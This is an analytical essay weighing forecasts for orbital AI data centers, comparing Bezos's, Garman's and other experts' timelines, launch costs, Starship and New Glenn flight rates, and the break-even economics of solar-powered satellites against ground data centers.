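Bezos would profit whether AI data centers move to space or stay on the ground. He owns Blue Origin, which would launch its own computers into orbit and sell launches to others. Google has already hired it to launch AI computing satellites in 2029 (Reuters, *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029*, 2026). But he is also executive chairman and a major shareholder of Amazon, which Moss describes as the world's largest cloud provider and which makes money from computers on the ground.

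Bezos has paid for Blue Origin by selling Amazon shares, which means that data centers on the ground have, in effect, helped to pay for his rockets. He told Sorkin that Blue Origin was now considering outside investors for the first time, so in May he had a particular reason to present space as a huge future business.

Bezos's companies haven't been consistent about the idea either. Amazon's satellite internet unit urged the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan for computing satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026). Forrester says the criticism came just days before Blue Origin applied to launch its own.

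A forecast of 10 to 20 years suits all these interests. It is soon enough to attract investors to Blue Origin, distant enough to protect Amazon's spending on data centers on the ground, and long enough for New Glenn to catch up with SpaceX's rockets. The forecast could still be right, and Bezos names conditions that outsiders can check. But Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, is less optimistic about the cost.

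## The case that large orbital data centers are a decade or more away

Most people who reject Musk's schedule still expect large orbital data centers, but later than he says. Others see little reason to build them at all, because they think it is easier to fix the power shortage on Earth than to move data centers to space. Cheap rockets would satisfy many in the first group but would not remove the second group's objection.

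### Garman's forecast

Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said on a podcast that large orbital data centers are "highly unlikely" in the next decade or two. His main reason was that rocket launches are "relatively infrequent and expensive", Giella reports.

Garman had made much the same argument at a conference in February, pointing out that racks of servers are heavy, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back*. He also said that there weren't yet enough rockets to launch a million satellites, and that Blue Origin might help if it got its costs "way down" (Business Chief's *Why AWS' CEO Says Space Data Centres Are Not a Near Prospect*). But he called some of the ideas compelling, and according to the summary in Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer*, he thinks space data centers will happen eventually.

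The number of launches needed supports him, at least with today's rockets. The consulting firm Bain estimates in *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* that putting one gigawatt of computing in orbit would take roughly 1,000 launches of Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX flies most. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025. At that rate, one gigawatt would take about six years, even if SpaceX launched nothing else.

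Proponents reply that Starship will make launches cheaper and more frequent. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument, and its publisher, Forethought, is a research group that doesn't sell rockets or satellites. It predicts that orbit will hold a negligible share of the world's computing before 2030 but could take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. Even in its slow scenario, where SpaceX can't reuse Starship rapidly until mid-2030, about 4 gigawatts reach orbit in 2031.

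That scenario isn't very slow, however. It has 18 Starships making 1,095 flights in a year, or about 61 each, but Forethought's middle estimate of launch costs assumes that a Starship lasts for about ten flights. At ten flights each, the 18 ships would launch about two thirds of a gigawatt. So even if Garman is too pessimistic, Forethought's figure for 2031 could still be much too high.

Garman's forecast is closer to Bezos's than it sounds. Both men say launch has to become much cheaper, and Bezos expects orbital data centers to cost less than those on the ground by about 2045. They could both be right if Garman is ruling out only the next decade. But if he means two decades, orbital data centers probably won't be economical before 2046, and Bezos is too optimistic.

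### The Government Accountability Office's assessment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, published a short assessment of data centers in space on 28 April 2026. It found that the basic parts, such as power and cooling systems, rely on mature technology, but that nobody has shown they can support a data center in orbit. Large data centers would need bigger solar arrays than anyone had launched and assembled in space, and cooling at a scale nobody had tested. Because companies have little ability to service satellites in orbit, they might also have to retire data centers sooner than other satellites.

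The assessment says public and private projects plan to deploy "some data center satellites" by the mid-2030s, but it doesn't forecast when large orbital data centers will arrive. Karen Howard, the GAO director responsible for the work, gave the better-known estimate to Giella in November. Howard expects data centers big enough to replace large ones on the ground to launch in the mid-2030s. That is a much bigger deployment than the assessment describes, and about as early as Bezos's earliest date for gigawatt scale.

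A constellation can avoid the problem the GAO raised about solar arrays. In Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026), Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, said the International Space Station's panels cover about half a football field and supply around 100 kilowatts on average. That is about 2,700 square meters, while the June design of AI1 needs only 600. SpaceX therefore needs thousands of ordinary arrays rather than a record-breaking one. De Weck said that even a 100-megawatt data center would have to be 500 to 1,000 times the size of the station's power supply. He thought that was feasible, but "certainly not in three years".

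### Doubts about 2030 to 2035

Kathleen Curlee, who studies the American space economy at Georgetown University, rejects both Musk's timeline and later dates. She said people in the industry talk about 2030 or 2035, but "I really don't think that's possible", according to *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026). She gave no date of her own, and she was discussing whether orbit could replace the huge AI sites on the ground, so a few working satellites in 2027 wouldn't prove her wrong.

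Goldman writes that many experts think meaningful scale is "decades away", but no expert quoted in the article says so. Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of Starship's engine at SpaceX and now runs Portal Space Systems, expected a working system to take at least three to five years and mass production to start after 2030. Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, said two to three years wasn't realistic "at the scale being promised", though he thought a cluster of three to five satellites might fly in that time.

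Boon Ooi, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Goldman that generating a gigawatt would take roughly one square kilometer of solar panels, which would be very heavy to launch. This understates the problem, because at 340 watts per square meter it would take nearly three square kilometers.

Curlee made that remark in February, seven months before Starship first delivered satellites to orbit, and SpaceX has since caught a returning upper stage. Thornburg warned even then that "You shouldn't bet against Elon". Giella reports that the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum also expects the technology within a few years, not decades. The forum wants companies to delay large deployments for environmental reasons, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate how soon they could happen. But its conclusion is about when the technology will be ready, not when there will be enough of it to matter,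 which was Curlee's point.

### Which doubters sell computing on the ground

Garman has an interest in the answer, since Amazon had more than 900 data centers on the ground in February. So does Raul Martynek, whose company, DataBank, runs 75. He said in April that "No one in data center land is losing any sleep." Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, sells AI services that run on the ground, said orbital data centers won't matter at scale this decade, but "There will come a time" (Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing*). He had reportedly considered buying a rocket company, or working with one, to launch orbital data centers.

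Google sells cloud computing from data centers on the ground, but it also stands to gain from computing in orbit. It runs Project Suncatcher, and its parent company owned about 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025. The first Suncatcher satellite launched on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that the project's leader, Travis Beals, said that day he didn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years. Beals had reason to sound hopeful, so his caution is more convincing than Martynek's.

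| Who | What they expect | Does their employer sell ground computing? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martynek, DataBank | Hard to believe within two or three years | Yes | Michigan Public |
| Altman, OpenAI | Nothing that matters at scale this decade | Yes, as AI services | Gizmodo |
| Thornburg, Portal Space Systems | Mass production after 2030 | No | Goldman |
| Beals, Google | No cost advantage before October 2031 | Yes | TechRadar |
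| Howard, GAO | Replacements for large ground sites in the mid-2030s | No | Giella |
| Curlee, Georgetown | No replacement for large ground sites by 2035 | No | Goldman |
| Garman, Amazon Web Services | Not practical before 2036, perhaps 2046 | Yes | Giella |

The people in the table who don't sell ground-based computing still reject Musk's 2028 date, but none of them supports the second decade in Garman's estimate. Curlee comes closest, and she rules out only the period up to 2035.

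### Fixing the power supply on Earth

Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* argues that companies should address the power shortage on Earth. Developers are waiting for gas turbines, large transformers and grid connections, and pay tariffs on solar panels. More factories and better rules could ease all of these problems. The article asks why Musk doesn't invest in companies that make the equipment he badly needs, and why he says nothing about new nuclear plants.

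According to the article, radiation and the lack of repairs in orbit are much harder to fix. Even a routine upgrade to newer chips would mean launching a new fleet.

The article overstates some of this. It says that training AI in orbit on ordinary chips would require three copies of every chip. Forethought instead assumes that satellites lose about 9 percent of their computing capacity a year, which an operator could cover by buying about 40 percent more launches and supporting hardware. The article also says that Meta was interrupted every few minutes while training a model on the ground, but the figure it reports, 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, is about one every three hours.

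The argument about power on Earth has better support. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) says the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and the problem is delivering it to them. A Duke University study found that the existing system could meet very large additions to demand, according to CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. Utilities build enough plants for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, so many plants have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center can use that spare capacity if its operator agrees to cut back during the peaks.

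Even Forethought, which is optimistic about orbital data centers, doesn't think power on the ground is a fundamental limit. Turbine makers can expand, and companies can run data centers off the grid on gas, solar panels and batteries if they pay more. But CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing. Both can be right, because more spending may ease that constraint within a few years.

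If utilities and turbine makers catch up in the early 2030s, large orbital data centers could become available just as the power shortage that makes them attractive ends. Philip Johnston of the orbital startup Starcloud told NPR in April that within six months companies would be leaving chips in warehouses for lack of power. Six months later, Amazon still planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, so it evidently expected to have power for most of its chips.

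Proponents' better reply is that permits may be harder to get than power. Amanda Peterson Corio, who oversees energy for Google's data centers, said that the United States has enough power and that permits and grid connection studies cause the delays. Corio thinks data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much and advised, "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." But TechRadar points out that avoiding permits is one reason companies want to go to orbit.

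Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 120 American data center projects, worth about $198 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research project Data Center Watch cited in 凤凰网's *亚马逊云科技CEO加尔曼强势回应数据中心反对声浪* (2026). Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, warned in October that communities were discussing more than 100 moratoriums. In August, Amazon Web Services withdrew plans for a large data center in Calvert County, Maryland, and two weeks later the county stopped approving new ones for six months.

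Garman has supplied some of the best evidence for moving data centers to orbit, though he used it to argue for building more of them on Earth. The $198 billion is less than Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026, and it includes projects that are only delayed. Opposition would have to stop a much larger share of construction before companies had to build in orbit at almost any price.

SpaceX responds that demand for AI will eventually outgrow what the Earth can supply. But the company warned investors that data centers on the ground could be enough if AI grows much more slowly, according to Kiplinger's *The Companies Placing Bets on Putting Data Centers in Space*.

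### Computing for other satellites

Kiplinger doubts that orbital data centers will grow beyond niche uses even in a decade or more. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* advises utilities and developers to focus on projects on the ground. It lists Earth observation, defense and autonomous spacecraft as possible niches, all of which use data that originates in space. The GAO also thinks small data centers for such data may be closer to maturity than large ones for training AI.

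An imaging satellite can collect terabytes of raw data, but it is in range of a ground station for only a few minutes on each pass and may transmit just a few gigabytes in that time, according to Breakthrough Journal. A computer in orbit could search the images for a wildfire and send down only the fire's location. This is useful even if computing costs more in orbit, because the alternative is to wait for the data or throw most of it away.

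Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, work through an example with assumed figures. A spacecraft has to detect an intrusion into its systems, and the answer must arrive within 250 milliseconds 99 percent of the time. A data center on the ground costs only 40 cents per event but takes 320 milliseconds, which is too slow. An orbital data center takes 180 milliseconds and costs $1.60, while the spacecraft's own computer takes 90 milliseconds and costs $2.40. For work like this, an orbital data center therefore competes mainly with the customer's onboard computer.

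The market for this work exists, but it is tiny by AI standards. Kepler Communications, a satellite network company, has described a system of 40 small Nvidia computers on 10 satellites (New Space Economy's *What Are the Potential Military Applications of Orbital Data Centers* (2026)). Such computers use at most about 60 watts each, so all 40 would draw at most about 2.4 kilowatts, a fiftieth of what one AI1 is meant to sustain.

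Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* forecasts 379 petabytes of data traffic for orbital data centers by 2035. Even if all of that came in one year, a single laser link of one terabit per second, roughly what SpaceX plans for each AI1, could carry it in five weeks. Traffic is only a rough guide to computing, but other satellites seem unlikely to need thousands of racks. Faster links could also shrink this market by letting satellites send more raw data to cheap computers on the ground.

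Armed forces might pay more than commercial customers for computing in orbit. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, says that orbital data centers are unlikely to match the cost of ground-based ones in the near term, but that their strategic value may outweigh the extra cost. Military customers might want computers physically separate from those on the ground, and their demand could justify some satellites long before commercial demand would.

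Proponents reply that orbital data centers don't have to depend on data from space. A typical question to a chatbot and its answer are a few kilobytes of text, so a satellite could serve people on the ground without sending much data either way. Bain also expects early orbital systems to suit inference better than training. The market for serving people on the ground is big enough for Musk's plans, but a satellite gains nothing in it from being close to data collected in space. It has to offer computing more cheaply than a data center on the ground, or sooner than anyone can get permission to build one.

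## Whether rockets will become cheap and frequent enough

Orbital data centers need much cheaper launches to compete with those on the ground, and more frequent launches to reach gigawatt scale. SpaceX's Starship is the most likely way to get both. By late 2026 it had made enough progress that a large fall in launch costs within ten years looks plausible. But Musk's schedule also needs a flight rate that nobody has come close to, which is less plausible than the fall in cost.

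### What a launch costs and what it sells for

People quote launch costs in dollars per kilogram, often without saying whether they mean SpaceX's cost or the customer's price. SpaceX's cost is what it spends to build, fuel and refurbish a rocket. The customer's price also includes SpaceX's profit and can be several times higher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, uses a Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram. It cites estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75 percent. If so, a launch costs SpaceX only about $900 per kilogram.

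SpaceX therefore has a big advantage over a company that has to buy its launches. Orbit could become the cheaper place for SpaceX's computers years before it does for Google's, although SpaceX gives up a profit whenever it uses a rocket that a customer would have paid for. Outsiders can't easily check SpaceX's launch costs. According to the blog Live in the Future, which quotes the share filing, SpaceX records no revenue when it launches its own Starlinks and counts the launch as part of the satellites' cost.

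A customer's price per kilogram also depends on how full the rocket is. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. The best-known figure for Falcon 9, about $2,720 per kilogram, comes from a 2018 NASA paper that divided an older price of $62 million by a load of 22.8 tons, according to New Space Economy. Falcon 9 can lift that much only if SpaceX throws the booster away, but the list price assumes that SpaceX gets it back. A company that buys a whole rocket for a light satellite pays far more per kilogram, as Contrary Research notes.

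Launch prices may not fall much even if rockets become cheaper to fly. SpaceX has raised its list price by 19 percent since 2018, while getting much better at reusing boosters. That increase is below inflation, so the price has fallen slightly in real terms. But SpaceX evidently kept most of the savings, because no competitor was cheap enough to make it share them.

The figures for Starship are mostly estimates of SpaceX's cost, and they vary a lot. Forethought estimates $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reuses the booster but builds a new upper stage for every flight. Tim Farrar, a satellite analyst quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), thinks a launch without full reuse could cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram. Forethought assumes a load of 180 tons and Farrar assumes 100, which explains part of the gap. With a 100-ton load, Forethought's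 figure would still be only $410 per kilogram.

SpaceX's long-term target is $10 to $100 per kilogram, which assumes that a $90 million Starship can fly 100 times, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. None of these figures includes the $15 billion already spent. To recover that from the first 100,000 tons it launches, SpaceX would have to add $150 per kilogram.

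Blue Origin doesn't publish a price for New Glenn. Press estimates run from about $68 million to $110 million a launch, and the rocket can carry 45 tons.

| Rocket | What the figure measures | Dollars per kilogram | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, shared with others | Price, after the first 50 kg | 7,000 | New Space Economy |
| Falcon 9, whole rocket | List price divided by 22.8 tons | 3,250 | Spaceflight Now for the price |
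| New Glenn, full | Estimated price | 1,500 to 2,400 | Press estimates |
| Starship, new ship each flight | Estimated cost | 228 to 1,000 | Forethought; Farrar |
| Starship, ten flights per vehicle | Estimated cost | 60 to 93 | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues; Forethought |
| Starship, long-term target | Cost | 10 to 100 | The Next Web |

### How Google arrived at $200 per kilogram

SpaceX and others often cite $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch would stop being the main obstacle to big projects in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues applied that price to an existing satellite, the Starlink V2 mini, which weighs 575 kilograms and has panels that they estimate produce 28 kilowatts. That is about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching each kilowatt would cost about $4,100, or a little over $800 a year if the satellite lasts five years.

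American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for each kilowatt of electricity they use. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching a power source costs roughly as much as buying electricity on the ground. At $3,600 per kilogram, it costs $14,700 per kilowatt each year, about five times the top of that range. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so a launch price of $200 would not by itself make orbit cheaper.

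For the date, the paper uses a learning curve, which assumes that a price falls by a fixed percentage every time an industry's total output doubles. SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. The projection starts from Falcon Heavy's debut, when the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tons. If *n* is the number of further doublings, the price reaches $200 when

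1,800 × 0.8ⁿ = 200,

which gives *n* ≈ 9.85. Doubling 400 tons that many times means launching about 370,000 more tons, or roughly 1,800 flights of a Starship that carries 200 tons. Spread over ten years, that is 180 flights a year, and the price reaches $200 around 2035.

The date therefore depends on the flight rate the researchers assumed. They calculate that if SpaceX launches only 104,000 tons by then, the price will be about $300. The result also depends on the learning rate, which they estimated at 18 to 24 percent, depending on the data they used. For the same 370,000 tons, the price would be about $255 at 18 percent and about $120 at 24 percent. They say they are not trying to predict the actual price.

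The bigger problem is that SpaceX has already moved a long way along this curve without its prices falling as predicted. Musk said in June that SpaceX launches around 2,500 tons a year. Adding just one year at that rate to the original 400 tons makes nearly three doublings, which should have cut the price to about $950 per kilogram. Instead, Falcon 9's list price rose. The paper argues that the relevant price is the one at a new rocket's introduction. That is reasonable, but it makes the projection depend largely on Starship, and on SpaceX passing the savings on to customers.

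The paper's other method estimates Starship's cost to SpaceX from the published plans for its fourth version. It gives about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, $60 or less if SpaceX uses every part ten times, and $15 or less if it uses them a hundred times. With ten uses, customers would pay under $250 even if SpaceX took a 75 percent profit margin. This is better evidence than the learning curve because it shows how reuse would bring the price down. But it assumes a load of 200 tons, and Farrar wrote in May that even 100 tons was "by no means a foregone conclusion".

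Bezos's factor of ten gives similar figures. A tenth of Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kilogram is $180, and a tenth of Falcon 9's $3,600 is $360. If Bezos meant the operator's own cost, the figure is $90, a tenth of $900. According to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, the prospectus says Starship could cut costs by up to 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. A 99 percent cut would bring the cost down to $185.

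So people with very different timelines roughly agree on how cheap launch has to get. Google's date for reaching that price, around 2035, matches the early end of the forecast Bezos gave in Turin. Musk's timeline requires that price about six years sooner.

### How many flights it would take

SpaceX plans to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which would mean lifting about a million tons annually. If Starship carries 100 tons at a time, that would take 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025.

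That plan assumes lighter satellites than AI1, and other engineers expect heavier ones. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) calculates that the solar panels, batteries, radiators and the rest of the spacecraft would together weigh 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, which is only 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton.

| Specific power | Weight of 100 gigawatts | 100-ton flights a year | Flights a day |
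|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's goal, 100 kW per ton | 1 million tons | 10,000 | 27 |
| AI1, 70 kW per ton | 1.4 million tons | 14,300 | 39 |
| Turyshev, 17 to 29 kW per ton | 3.4 to 5.9 million tons | 34,000 to 59,000 | 93 to 162 |

Forethought is far more optimistic about orbital computing than Turyshev, but its slow scenario, which assumes 150 tons a flight, still works out to only about 24 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX may have found ways to build AI1 with a third of that mass per kilowatt. But it hasn't published AI1's mass or flown one, so estimates of how many flights are needed based on AI1 are probably too low.

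The room inside Starship may also limit how many satellites it can carry. A hundred tons of AI1s would be roughly 50 satellites, and on its flights to orbit in 2026 Starship carried 26 Starlink V3s, which are smaller than AI1s. If Starship could fit only 26 AI1s, each flight would deliver about 3 megawatts, and a gigawatt would take 320 flights instead of 143. The 2026 flights were tests, so Starship can perhaps hold more. But rockets carry less to a dawn-dusk orbit than their advertised maximum, because they fly nearly over the poles and get no push from the Earth's rotation.

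The satellites also wear out. SpaceX's full constellation would have a million satellites and 120 gigawatts of computing, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). If their chips last about five years, SpaceX would have to retire 200,000 satellites a year, according to *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*. Replacing them would take more than nine flights a day at AI1's specific power.

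Musk expects SpaceX to go from launching 2,500 tons a year to launching a million in about three years, a 400-fold increase. He also said Starship would eventually fly "more than once per hour", which fits with 10,000 flights a year, or one every 53 minutes. SpaceX grew faster in the 2020s than any launch company before it, but Forethought's figures show its annual launches rising less than sevenfold in five years, from 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025.

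Reaching a gigawatt once would take far fewer flights, 143 at AI1's specific power or 340 to 590 at Turyshev's. At the 180 flights a year in Google's projection, SpaceX could finish in one to three and a half years if it used most of them for computing satellites. If Starship is flying that often by the early 2030s, a shortage of rockets won't keep orbital data centers from reaching a gigawatt.

### What Starship did in 2026

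SpaceX flew the third version of Starship four times between May and mid-November. On Flight 12, on 22 May, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during ascent and others failed as the booster tried to return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Flight 13, on 24 July, carried 20 Starlink V3 satellites (ABC News, *SpaceX launches Starship on test flight, this time with most advanced Starlinks*, 2026) but, as planned, didn't reach orbit. Its booster came down on target but hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).

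Starship reached orbit for the first time on Flight 14, on 28 September, and released 26 satellites. Flight 15 launched on 13 November with another 26. The next day, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning ship, which no tower had done before, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

SpaceX had planned to catch the booster on the same flight but called off the attempt over safety concerns (Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026)) and sent it toward the Gulf of Mexico. The booster exploded before splashdown, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026).

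By mid-November, Starship had put 52 working satellites into orbit. SpaceX had caught one ship but had never reflown one. It had caught boosters of the previous version several times and reflown at least one, but it had not yet recovered both the ship and the booster from the same flight. Flights were seven to nine weeks apart. Launching a gigawatt a year would take a flight about every two and a half days, even if AI1 satellites are as light as SpaceX says they will be.

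### Where New Glenn stands

New Glenn is much further behind. It reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, and Blue Origin landed its booster for the first time that November. In 2026 it lost a customer's satellite before the launch-pad explosion in May.

New Glenn's design limits it more than its accidents do. Blue Origin throws away the rocket's upper stage on every flight. According to Forethought, the company studied a reusable one from 2021 to 2025, then shelved the project. Blue Origin plans a larger version of the rocket, perhaps in 2027, that can carry more than 70 tons.

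If Blue Origin could build satellites as light for their power as AI1, the full Project Sunrise constellation, at 5 to 8 gigawatts, would weigh about 74,000 to 110,000 tons. The current New Glenn would need roughly 1,600 to 2,500 flights to launch it. At the 100 flights a year that Blue Origin's chief executive wants, that would take 16 to 25 years, and the first satellites would have needed replacing several times by then. The larger version of New Glenn would still take 10 to 16 years.

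Blue Origin will therefore need either a fully reusable rocket or a far higher flight rate to build Sunrise as described. It could still launch a first gigawatt in about 320 New Glenn flights.

### What reuse has to achieve for each timeline

Musk's first target, a rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, would require little reuse of Starships. In Forethought's fast scenario, SpaceX has at least 48 Starships by early 2028, so each would have to fly only three times a year. If SpaceX built 12 ships a month, it could use a new one for every flight, though Farrar expects upper-stage production to limit how often Starship flies.

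The next target, ten gigawatts a year by the end of 2028, would take about 1,430 flights. Those same 48 ships would each have to fly every 12 days on average. SpaceX's fastest turnaround for a Falcon 9 booster is nine days, and a booster returns at a much lower speed than a ship coming back from orbit. For 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029, SpaceX would have to launch 14,300 times. If it met its goal of building 365 ships a year, each would have to last about 39 flights. No Falcon booster has been reused more than 33 times, and about 15 reuses is typical.

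Musk also predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI by early 2029. In Forethought's cost model, this requires each ship to fly at least ten times. SpaceX landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, flew one again in March 2017 and flew one for the tenth time in May 2021. If the ship follows the same path from its first catch in November 2026, it will make its tenth flight around April 2032. For Musk to be right, the ship would have to go from first catch to tenth flight in less than half the time the booster took from first landing to tenth flight. SpaceX knows far more about reuse than it did in 2015, but the ship is also harder to reuse than a booster.

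Bezos's dates allow much more time. If SpaceX flies Starship 180 times a year, close to the number of launches it already makes with Falcon 9, and each ship lasts ten flights, it has to build only 18 ships a year. Even if SpaceX falls well short of that flight rate, a price of $300 per kilogram in the mid-2030s would meet the tenfold reduction if measured from Falcon 9's price.

Garman objected that launches are infrequent and expensive. That would remain true into the 2040s only if Starship ran into serious problems or SpaceX kept prices high for everyone else.

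### What could delay it

If launches don't become cheap and frequent enough, the heat shield is the most likely cause. The underside of the ship heats to more than 1,400°C as it returns, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem", Forethought notes. He wants SpaceX to catch the ship, put it back on the launch stand and fly it again with no repairs or lengthy inspection. The ship that came back in November survived after circling the Earth 14 times, but how much work it needs before it can fly again matters more. NASA's Space Shuttle also came back from orbit intact, but workers then spent months preparing it for the next flight.

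Repairs would probably hurt the schedule more than the cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that refurbishing a Starship after each flight costs 1 percent of its value. When they raised this to 15 percent, the launch cost for a ship flown a hundred times rose from $15 to $38 per kilogram, which is still very cheap. But a ship that spends a month in the workshop between flights can fly at most 12 times a year, and SpaceX would need about 1,200 such ships to launch 100 gigawatts of AI1s.

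SpaceX also needs Starship for Starlink V3 and NASA's Moon program, which will take flights that might have carried computing satellites. Accidents could further reduce the number of flights. The explosion in May stopped New Glenn's flights for months, and SpaceX would lose a large share of its capacity if a Starship destroyed one of its few launch towers.

Each Starship burns about 4,500 tons of liquid oxygen and methane, so launch sites would need about 175,000 tons a day for 39 daily flights. Forethought reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, has approved SpaceX's sites for a combined 145 Starship flights a year. If Starship carried nothing else, that would be just enough to launch one gigawatt of AI1s a year, or about half a gigawatt of the heavier satellites Forethought assumes.

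Forethought expects the government to raise the limit, because two presidential orders in 2025 told agencies to speed up launch reviews. Google's 180 flights a year would require raising it by only a quarter. Musk's target for the end of 2029 would require raising it about a hundredfold in three years. People living near the sites would also have to put up with dozens of launches and landings a day, and regulators would have to weigh the pollution.

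## Whether free sunlight can pay for going to orbit

An orbital data center saves its owner the cost of electricity, a building and a cooling plant, but the owner has to buy a satellite, launch it, and replace it when it fails or wears out. At the launch prices Starship may reach in the 2030s, the electricity savings from free sunlight could pay for the launch. It is much less clear that they could also help pay for the satellite.

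### The break-even test

Both kinds of data center need the same chips, so the price of the chips cancels out as long as they work equally well in both places. Orbit reaches cost parity when, for each kilowatt of computing,

launch + satellite body + losses from failure and short life = electricity + building + cooling.

The satellite body means everything except the chips, including the solar panels, the radiator and the frame.

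In the simplest case, the satellite's body costs as much as the building and cooling it replaces, and nothing fails. The money saved on electricity then has to pay for the launch. A kilowatt of computing that runs nonstop for five years uses about 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,630 at 6 cents each. If the satellite weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX's long-term goal, the owner can pay up to $263 per kilogram for launch without losing money.

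The answer depends heavily on the satellite's mass, the price of electricity and how long the satellite lasts. The last three columns give the highest launch price, in dollars per kilogram, that the electricity saving would cover. AI1 would weigh about 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt by SpaceX's figures, and Turyshev uses 40 in his cost example.

| Electricity price and satellite life | Saved per kilowatt | At 10 kg per kW | At 14.3 kg per kW | At 40 kg per kW |
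|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents, 3 years | $1,580 | 158 | 110 | 39 |
| 6 cents, 5 years | $2,630 | 263 | 184 | 66 |
| 6 cents, 10 years | $5,260 | 526 | 368 | 131 |
| 8.34 cents, 5 years | $3,660 | 366 | 256 | 91 |
| 25 cents, 5 years | $10,960 | 1,096 | 767 | 274 |

The 6 and 25 cents are the ends of the range that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use for American data centers. The 8.34 cents is an average from Epoch AI, a research group that models data-center costs, so the last row is far from typical. The chips would be badly out of date by the end of a ten-year life. Forethought expects new chips to do 5 to 10 times as much work per watt every few years, so it assumes that operators retire satellites after five years.

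The owner also pays for the launch up front, but would have paid for the electricity over five years. If borrowing costs 10 percent a year, $2,630 of future bills is worth about $2,000 today. The affordable launch price drops from $263 to about $200 per kilogram.

Nobody has flown a computing satellite that weighs only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, but *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a design for one. The solar cells, chips and radiator would be built into the same thin panels, with 16,000 panels joined into a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. The satellite would supply 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tons, or 9.4 kilograms per kilowatt, but it would need custom versions of nearly every part. Existing Starlink satellites weigh 20 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power, according to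 figures in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), and they don't carry a rack of servers.

### What the satellite can afford to cost

The example assumed that the satellite body costs no more than the building and cooling it replaces. Epoch AI estimates that a ground data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt to build, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The satellite body replaces that second part, which costs $14,000 per kilowatt.

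But a building lasts much longer than a satellite. In Epoch AI's cost model, owning a facility costs 13 percent of its price each year, including the cost of capital. For servers, which companies replace sooner, the figure is 24 percent. If a satellite body lasts only as long as the servers inside it, it must cost less than about $7,600 per kilowatt to be cheaper to own than the building. The electricity saving raises that limit by about $2,500. The owner therefore has roughly $10,000 per kilowatt to spend on the body, the launch and any losses together.

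At $200 per kilogram, launching AI1 would take just under $2,900 of that, leaving about $7,000 for the satellite itself. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts satellite hardware at $22 per watt today and says it must fall to $11. Even $11 per watt is $11,000 per kilowatt, which is more than the whole budget before launch costs. If that estimate is right, the satellite is a bigger obstacle to cost parity than the rocket, unless data centers on the ground become much more expensive.

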